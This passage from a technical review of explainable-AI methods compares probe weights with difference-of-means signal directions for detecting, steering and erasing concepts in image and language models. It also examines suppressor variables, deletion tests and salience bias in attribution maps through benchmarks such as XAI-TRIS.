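To check CAVs against a known answer, Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to two medical datasets. In ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 skin photographs, they put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. In a collection of about 12,600 hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. They also used the image generator FunnyBirds to make cartoon birds in ten classes. One body part defined each class, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts were random. They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset, and the final version of the paper (Pahde et al., 2025) adds ReXNet and a vision transformer.

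For each image, they computed the true concept direction by subtracting the activations without the concept from those with it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the SVM weights were, but the weights better separated activations with the concept from those without it. The first result follows partly from the arithmetic, because the average difference between paired activations equals the difference between the two groups' means. It confirms that the pattern describes how adding the concept changes the activations, but the effect on the networks' behaviour needs separate tests.

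One such test used TCAV on the birds. Since only one body part defines each class, the score for that part should be far from 0.5. The patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks. The weights of four kinds of classifier gave such scores only for ResNet18, where the sensitivity was spread over the whole image. This measure ignores the sign, so a network that always responded in the wrong direction would also score perfectly. However, maps of the sensitivity at each image position showed positive values on the correct body part for the patterns and noise for the weights.

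The second test used Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) to remove shortcuts. This method trains a network further with a penalty of (g·h)² to keep the class score from changing along the concept direction. The table gives the results for VGG16. "With artifact" means that every test image contained the timestamp or was brightened.

| Direction penalized | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, with artifact | Skin, unaltered | Skin, with artifact | Attribution on the timestamp |
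|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 50% | 82% | 28% | 62% |
| Lasso weights | 77% | 55% | 82% | 30% | 60% |
| Logistic regression weights | 72% | 63% | 82% | 37% | 54% |
| Ridge weights | 71% | 61% | 82% | 31% | 59% |
| SVM weights | 69% | 70% | 81% | 36% | 55% |
| Pattern | 78% | 75% | 80% | 69% | 26% |

In the Gaussian example, a strong penalty along the weights (1, 2) makes the gradient perpendicular to them, for example (2, −1). Adding the artifact moves the activations by (3, 0), so the class score still changes by 6. A strong penalty along (1, 0), the direction of that shift, makes the gradient perpendicular to the shift, for example (0, 1), so the artifact no longer affects the score.

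The results for the other networks are more mixed. In ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on timestamped images from 54% to 73%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84% to 76%. On brightened X-rays, accuracy was 74% with the logistic regression weights and 67% with the pattern. Gains on skin photographs with real band-aids were small because the networks hardly relied on the band-aids. In VGG16, the pattern raised accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid from 75% to 79%, while weights raised it to between 76% and 78%.

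Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalize sensitivity to a concept in a similar way, both during the original training and afterwards. They too treat a probe as a filter and the difference of means as a pattern. They tested such penalties on a version of the bird-photograph dataset Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicted the species. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of images reached its ceiling.

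### Adding a direction to activations

Steering a network means adding a vector to a layer's activations while the network runs, to change its output. Suppose that, in the Gaussian layer, someone wants to add the concept to an average example without it. This example is at (−1.5, 0), and the average example with the concept is at (1.5, 0).

| | Step along the signal | Step along the weights |
|---|---|---|
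| Vector added | (3, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) |
| Length | 3 | 1.34 |
| Rise in the probe's score x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Shift in neuron 2, in standard deviations | 0 | 3.1 |
| New activations | (1.5, 0) | (−0.9, 1.2) |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average with the concept | 0 | 3.1 |

Both steps raise the probe's score by 3, so the probe classifies the two results with equal confidence. The step along the weights is less than half as long as the other, but it gets most of its effect from neuron 2, which is unrelated to the concept and normally varies little. Fewer than 1 in 100 real examples with the concept are as far from their average as the result of this step, and the result is even further from the average of examples without the concept.

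The effect of a step depends on what the later layers compute. If they use only neuron 1, the step along the weights has a fifth of the intended effect. If they use neuron 2 for something else, the step changes that too. But if they compute x₁ + 2x₂, the step along the weights has the same effect as the step along the signal and is shorter. The signal direction is therefore the safer choice for imitating natural examples, but it may not be the most efficient way to change a particular output.

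### Removing a concept

To erase a concept from the activations, one needs both directions. A linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression, can achieve a lower loss than a constant score only if the activations have nonzero covariance with the label. For a concept with two values, this means that the two class means differ. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this covariance with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For activations that average zero and a concept with two values, the new activations are

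x − a (w·x),

where w is the least-squares weight vector, a is the difference of means, and their lengths are scaled so that w·a = 1. The weights measure how much of the concept the example seems to contain, and the signal direction says what to subtract. This is also the residual in the proof of the Haufe transformation.

The next table compares LEACE in the Gaussian layer with simply removing the component along one direction.

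| Component removed | Remaining activations | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the weights (1, 2) | Along (2, −1) | 0.53 | 90% |
| Along the signal (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 3.27 | 50% |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 2.67 | 50% |

Removing the component along the weights makes the old probe useless, but a newly trained probe is still right 90% of the time. Removing the component along the signal works but discards everything in neuron 1. LEACE uses the covariance matrix to identify the part of neuron 1 that can be predicted from neuron 2, which is noise, and keeps that part. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers trained with a convex loss. In the Waterbirds experiments, Fel and colleagues found that both LEACE and projecting out a direction could leave information in the covariance of the activations, which a quadratic classifier recovered.

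### Probes and differences of means in language models

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector of several thousand activations at every layer. The results so far suggest using the weights to detect a concept in these vectors and the signal direction to steer towards it.

Early comparisons partly support this. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe. They also multiplied the difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix to make a probe. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests both detection and steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the AxBench comparison shows a trained probe and the difference of means can detect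 a concept equally well but have different effects when used for steering. This fits the second half of the rule better than the first.

*AxBench* also applies the rule to sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. Each feature has an encoder vector (a backward model), which computes how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder vector (a forward model), which is added to the reconstruction. The benchmark uses the encoder vector for detection and the decoder vector for steering. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes its main conclusion that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

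Sometimes the choice between probe and difference of means hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the weights of a logistic regression with the difference of means in two models:

| Concept | Model | Average cosine between the directions | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen | 0.98 | 11° |
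| Honesty | Llama | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen | 0.80 | 37° |

The angle was largest where the classes overlapped most. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it optimizes the separation of the classes. That is a good reason to use it to decide which tokens need steering, one of its uses in the paper, but its weights may not be the best vector to add.

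### Every direction between the two

Sadeghi and Becker tested the rule more thoroughly by measuring detection and steering for a whole series of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is the path that a ridge penalty produces, ending at the difference of means when k is very large. They tested 13 values of k and the difference of means itself in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment.

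A direction can seem to steer well simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words.

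In the table, k is in units of the average within-class variance per activation. The last two columns give the steering effect at k = 1, which is close to the best probe's k, divided by the steering effect of the difference of means.

| Concept | Model | Best k for detection | Best k for steering | Steering at k = 1 | Steering at k = 1, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
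| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering is closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection is. The same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In detection, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time using the best probes, and 60–89% of the time using the difference of means.

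Geometry explains much of this. For directions near the best probe, the cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. If the model's behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the difference of means, a cosine of 0.25 and a push of 1.5 give a relative effect of about 0.38. Predictions made this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every row, but they were too low for sentiment and for Gemma.

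The same distinction applies when moving a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from the first model to the second transfers it. A probe's weights compute a score, so the transpose of the map from the second model to the first transfers them. The earlier rule for units is a special case of this. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The comparison is only approximate, because the two percentages measure different things and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

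### Exceptions to the rule

The difference of means was rarely the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly. Much of this advantage came from a mismatch between texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered prompts with only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. A signal direction is specific to the data it comes from, so it may describe a different change from the one that steering requires.

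Gemma is an exception for another reason. Its difference of means contains a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering, and a moderate k shrinks this component. Sampling error could produce a similar component in any model, because the averages of two finite groups differ by chance, mostly in the directions where the activations vary most. With matched texts, the direction at k = 1 steered Gemma's truthfulness better than the difference of means, but mainly because the difference of means had lost two thirds of its effect.

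A third concept, "unknown", separates questions that a model can answer from those it can't. Steering towards it makes models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the probe direction raised the rate of "I don't know" by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, about as much as the difference of means (30 and 18). In LLaMA, the probe direction raised it by only 32 points, compared with 44 for the difference of means. The best probes for this concept had a k between 3 and 32 in at least some of the tests, so they were already partway to the difference of means.

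The first half of the rule, using the weights to detect a concept, fails when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance matrix. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million different variances and covariances. With fewer examples than activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the training examples of each class do not vary in some directions. As k approaches zero, the formula relies entirely on those directions and separates the training examples perfectly. New examples do vary in those directions, so the formula can misclassify them.

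Having slightly more examples than activations is not enough either. If the noise is Gaussian and the class means are known, estimating the covariance matrix from n examples of d activations multiplies the distance between the class means and the cut-off, in noise standard deviations, by about √(1 − d/n) when n and d are large. In the Gaussian example, this distance is 2.31 for the best weights and 1.49 for the difference of means. If a large layer had the same two distances, the estimated weights would be better than the difference of means only with more than 1.7 examples per activation, or about 7,000 examples for LLaMA's 4,096 activations. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. A penalty makes the weights usable with less data by moving them towards the difference of means, so with very little data the two may detect the concept equally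 well. The penalty is also one reason why a concept's vector can change with the data and the training, a problem that *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes for probes in language models.

The second half of the rule, steering along the signal direction, fails when concepts occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" are similar in a dataset of celebrity photographs, because both are common in pictures of men. Suppose one neuron is +1 for a beard and −1 otherwise, and a second does the same for a necktie. Suppose also that each concept is present in half of the photographs and the two neurons agree in 80%. The difference of means for "beard" is then (2, 1.2), so steering along it also raises the necktie neuron. The best probe's weights are (1, 0), which is the desired direction here. With labels for both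 concepts, one can instead regress the activations on the two labels together, which gives (1, 0) for the beard and (0, 1) for the necktie.

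## Testing an explanation for false attributions

People usually test an explanation by deleting the inputs it marks as important and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Kindermans and colleagues ran this kind of test on VGG-16, using image patches. If performance drops a lot, people call the explanation faithful. But deleting a suppressor also lowers performance, so an explanation that marks suppressors as important can score better on this test than one that correctly leaves them out.

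### Deletion and permutation

The simplest way to delete an input from a linear model is to set its weight to zero. In papers on images, the general deletion procedure is called pixel flipping. Permutation instead shuffles an input's values between cases, so the input keeps its distribution but loses its relation to the label and to the other inputs. With either method, the input's score is the resulting increase in error.

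In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues derive both scores for their two-channel Gaussian problem, where only channel 1 contains the label and the noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. They scale the best weights to length 1, which gives

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²).

With the average squared difference between score and label as the error, the results are:

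| Test | Channel 1 (signal) | Channel 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2α − α² + α²s₁²(2c² − 1) | α²c²s₁² |
| Permutation | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² | 2α²c²s₁² |

Deleting the suppressor, channel 2, raises the noise variance in the classifier's output from α²s₁²(1 − c²) to α²s₁², so its deletion score is α²s₁²c², the variance it had been cancelling. Permuting the channel doubles the score because the shuffled channel no longer cancels any noise and also adds its own variance, which is the same amount. Both scores are zero only if the noises in the two channels are uncorrelated.

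For example, let the noise variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation 0.8. The weights are then (0.70, −0.71).

| Change to the inputs | Squared error | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | – | 96.9% |
| Delete channel 2 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 86.8% |
| Permute channel 2 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 80.9% |
| Delete channel 1 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Permute channel 1 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 50% |

Deleting the suppressor doubles the error, although the suppressor has no relation to the label. Retraining the classifier afterward doesn't reduce the error, because the best classifier that uses only channel 1 is also right 86.8% of the time.

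The signal channel still gets the higher score here, but the order can reverse if several inputs share the signal. Suppose four sensors each record the signal plus the heartbeat, s + d, and a fifth records only d. As before, s is +1 or −1 and d is +2 or −2. A classifier with a small ridge penalty gives each of the first four sensors a weight of about ¼ and the fifth a weight of about −1. Deleting the fifth sensor raises the squared error by 4 and makes half of the decisions wrong. Deleting one of the other four raises the error by only 0.31, and every decision is still correct.

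An explanation of this classifier that follows the weights ranks the fifth sensor first, while one that follows the signal direction ranks it last. A deletion test that removes each explanation's highest-ranked sensor favors the first explanation by a wide margin. That result is right for finding the sensor whose removal most harms the classifier, but wrong for finding sensors whose readings vary with the label. Similarly, PatternAttribution's success in the patch test is evidence that it finds pixels the network relies on, not that it avoids suppressors.

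Wilming and colleagues (2022) add that changing one input at a time ignores its correlations with the others. The altered cases don't follow the distribution of the training data, so they reveal little about how the model behaves in its intended use.

### A linear benchmark with a known answer

To test whether an explanation finds the label in the data, one needs data in which the correct answer is known. Wilming and colleagues generated such data as images of 8 × 8 pixels, using

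x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η,

where a is the signal direction, y the label, d the distractor's direction, ρ its random strength and η Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels. As in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the signal and the distractor overlap in the upper left corner, while the lower left contains only the signal and the upper right only the distractor. Anything that an explanation marks in the right half of the image is therefore a false positive.

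They varied the signal's share λ₁ from 0 to 0.08 and split the rest equally between the distractor and the noise. At each of five signal strengths they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each and used the other 200 for validation. They then compared the absolute values of each explanation with the true set of signal pixels, using two scores:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random pixel with signal gets a higher importance than a random pixel without it. A perfect explanation scores 1 and a random one 0.5.
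- PREC90 sets the threshold so that about 90% of the pixels without signal fall below it, and measures what share of the pixels above it contain signal.

The second score mainly penalizes explanations that assign high importance to pixels outside the signal. It penalizes missing some signal pixels only lightly, because a particular classifier may not use all of them.

At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the explanations differed greatly:

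| Performance | Methods |
|---|---|
| Close to perfect | Recovered pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution |
| Good but more variable | Correlation of each pixel with the output |
| Moderate | SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP |
| Poor | LIME, permutation importance, Anchors |

Anchors searches for a small set of inputs that keeps the decision the same in nearby cases. LIME and permutation importance stayed at an AUROC of about 0.6 even when the signal was strong. The raw weights also marked the upper right corner. Permutation importance and LRP gave that corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains the signal without the distractor. SHAP did only moderately well, although Wilming and colleagues used its observational version, which accounts for correlations.

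In a harder version, the signal was only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it completely. The classifiers were slightly less accurate and had to rely more on the suppressor pixels. The PREC90 of the methods that mark suppressors dropped considerably.

The successful methods had an advantage because the data follow exactly the linear forward model that the recovered pattern assumes. The correct answer is also the same for every image, so the benchmark cannot penalize a method whose maps barely change from image to image. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best at explaining single images, but each of their maps looked almost the same as the method's average map and barely resembled the image it was meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

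### Nonlinear tasks with known answers

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to problems that a linear classifier cannot solve. Their images contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

| Task | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right |
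| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they multiply the background instead of adding to it |
| Translation and rotation | A T-shape or an L-shape at a random place, turned by a multiple of 90° |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the class depending on whether their signs match |

Each task has three kinds of background: independent noise in every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighboring pixels are correlated, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because a background pixel next to a shape contains much of the same noise as the shape's own pixels, so a network can use the background pixel to remove that noise.

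Clark and colleagues found that popular attribution methods were often no better than random scores or edge filters, which compute where brightness changes sharply and do not use the model. An attribution method can therefore score well on an image with a clear outline without revealing anything about the network. Explanations of different network architectures trained on the same task could also differ widely.

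These tasks need a different definition of the correct answer than the linear benchmark does. In the XOR task, as with the hallway light, each pixel of the T-shape is positive equally often in both classes, so on its own it is independent of the label. The statistical association property would therefore allow a method to leave out both shapes, but *XAI-TRIS* counts every pixel of the shapes as important. This is reasonable, though the benchmark then tests something slightly different from the property that motivated it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses the same rule to evaluate PatternLocal.

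### Attributions that follow the picture

In one of the best-known successes for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to an image classifier whose classes included horses and cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as evidence that LRP can reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods also highlight a watermark that is unrelated to the class.

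The researchers used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and varied which ones had a translucent watermark. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had it. In the balanced condition, half of each class did. In the third condition, none did. For each condition, they trained 25 convolutional networks of one standard design, from five random starting points on each of five splits of the data.

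The next table gives the networks' average AUROC, which here is the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermark in test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks from the confounded condition relied on the watermark, since they performed much worse when it no longer indicated the class. The networks from the balanced condition performed equally well with and without it. An attribution method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the first group than for the second.

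To check this, Clark and colleagues added the watermark to every test image and compared the average importance of the watermark's pixels with the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark's pixels receive no more importance than average. The table shows results averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
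| DeConvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε variant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ variant | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness of the image itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same images had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. Across all three conditions, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. When only the confounded and balanced conditions were compared, the type of training explained only 2–3% of the variance. This difference was statistically significant but too small to help anyone inspecting a single map.

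Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend more on salience, or how much something stands out in the picture, than on what the network has learned. In a second experiment that supports this, they trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. In the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Every method except DeConvNet gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter test images, regardless of which images the network was trained on.

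They also repeated the watermark experiment with inverted color values, so that 0 stood for the brightest color and 1 for the darkest. The images and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, as did integrated gradients in two of the three conditions. The formulas for a linear classifier suggest that this happened because these methods multiply a gradient by the input's distance from a baseline of zero, and the inversion gave the bright watermark values close to zero. DeConvNet, which does not multiply by the input, continued to highlight the watermark.

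Clark and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the attributions, which may hide some of the difference between networks. In the two-sensor example, the attributions 3 and −3 for the heartbeat cancel in the classifier's output but not in the average of their absolute values. A network from the balanced condition could similarly have large positive and negative attributions on the watermark that sum to almost zero. Summing the signed attributions over the watermark might therefore separate the two groups of networks better.

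The high ratios for networks that had never seen a watermark are also partly right. Those networks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty and information about the class both have some influence. They tested only one type of network, used the methods' default settings and did not control for what other parts of the images revealed about the class.

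Following salience is a different fault from marking suppressors. A gradient that marks a suppressor still describes the classifier correctly, but a map that stays nearly the same when the network has learned something different describes even the network poorly. Multiplying by a covariance matrix is meant to correct the marking of suppressors and does nothing specific about following salience.

Salience can also make an attribution method look better than it is. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from their surroundings, so a method that highlights whatever stands out will seem to have found the disease. Clark and colleagues therefore ask for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

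### Checking an explanation on your own data

Wilming and colleagues recommend in their 2022 paper that simulations with realistic data from the field in question become common practice. For a linear classifier, the following procedure does this with the covariance of a real dataset:

1. Subtract each class's average from its cases, and compute the within-class covariance matrix Σ from the remainders.
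2. Choose a signal direction a in which some entries are zero.
3. Draw random noise with covariance Σ for as many cases as the real dataset has. Give each case a random label, +1 or −1, and add the label times a.
4. Adjust the length of a until a classifier is about as accurate as on the real data. With Gaussian noise, the best possible accuracy is Φ(√(a·Σ⁻¹a)), so an accuracy of 90% requires a·Σ⁻¹a to be about 1.64.
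5. Train the same kind of classifier as for the real data, with the same penalty, and compute its weights, its attributions and its recovered pattern.
6. Compare each of them with a, for example by AUROC and PREC90, and repeat the whole procedure with new noise and with other signal directions.

If the noise is far from Gaussian, one can reuse the remainders from step 1 instead of drawing new noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda similarly added an artificial signal to real resting brain activity. If there are fewer cases than inputs, the estimated covariance matrix needs shrinkage before one draws noise from it. Otherwise, the simulated noise would be missing in some directions, which would make the task too easy.

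Testing several signal directions is important because, with the same covariance matrix, the weights can look reliable for some directions and misleading for others. The table uses the covariance matrix from the earlier Gaussian example. Each planted signal allows 99% accuracy, and the results are for unlimited data.

| Planted signal | Best weights (largest set to 1) | Recovered pattern (largest set to 1) | What the weights suggest |
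|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | Channel 2 matters most, which is wrong |
| (0, 0.58) | (0.29, 1) | (0, 1) | Channel 2 matters most, which is right |
| (2.34, −0.69) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.29) | Channel 2 has no signal, which is wrong |

The first two rows have similar weights but opposite signals. Someone who tested only the second signal would conclude that ranking channels by weight is safe for this dataset.

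The next check is to retrain the classifier on many samples drawn with replacement from the real cases, and measure how much the weights and the recovered pattern vary. In the Gaussian example with 200 cases and the signal in channel 1, least squares gives channel 2 a weight of about 1.12, with a standard error of 0.08. This weight would be clearly different from zero in every resample, although channel 2 contains no signal. Channel 2's entry in the signal direction would be about 0, with a standard error of 0.03, while channel 1's entry would be 1.5. Stability across resamples therefore rules out sampling error as the reason for a large weight, but it doesn't rule out suppression.

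An input with a stable nonzero weight and no detectable relation to the label is a candidate suppressor. A test for any kind of statistical dependence is better for detecting such a relation than a test for covariance alone. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only those inputs that an attribution method marks and that also depend on the label. This removes suppressors, but like any test of one input at a time, it would also remove both hallway switches.

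Attribution maps for image networks need further controls. The comparison should include the raw image and the output of an edge filter, because an attribution map that resembles either may depend little on the network. Inverting the color values and retraining the network shows whether the map depends on how the image stores brightness. If a map highlights a suspected shortcut, the best control is to train a second network on data where the shortcut is equally common in both classes. If the second network's map highlights the shortcut just as strongly, the first map was not evidence that the first network had learned it.

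### Suppressors in real data

A simulation can show that a method would give false attributions for a certain signal, but not what the real signal is. The result also depends on the simulation's assumptions, which in the procedure above are that the label shifts only the averages and that the noise is the same in both classes. A deep network may rely on interactions that no such simulation contains. Planting pairs of interacting signals, as in the XOR task, covers only one kind of interaction.

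With real data, it is also impossible to prove that an input is a suppressor, because no finite sample can establish that the input is independent of the label. In the Gaussian example with 200 cases, a 95% confidence interval for channel 2 would allow the class averages to differ by up to 0.28 standard deviations.

No one knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming and colleagues write that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and they do not claim that their results hold everywhere. They deliberately built suppressors into their data, so their benchmarks show which methods are vulnerable but don't measure how common the problem is. Stefan Haufe co-authored the pattern transformation, both benchmarks and the salience study, so tests by unrelated groups would be especially valuable. One such test, by Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda,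 found a milder problem, with weights that often resembled the planted signal.
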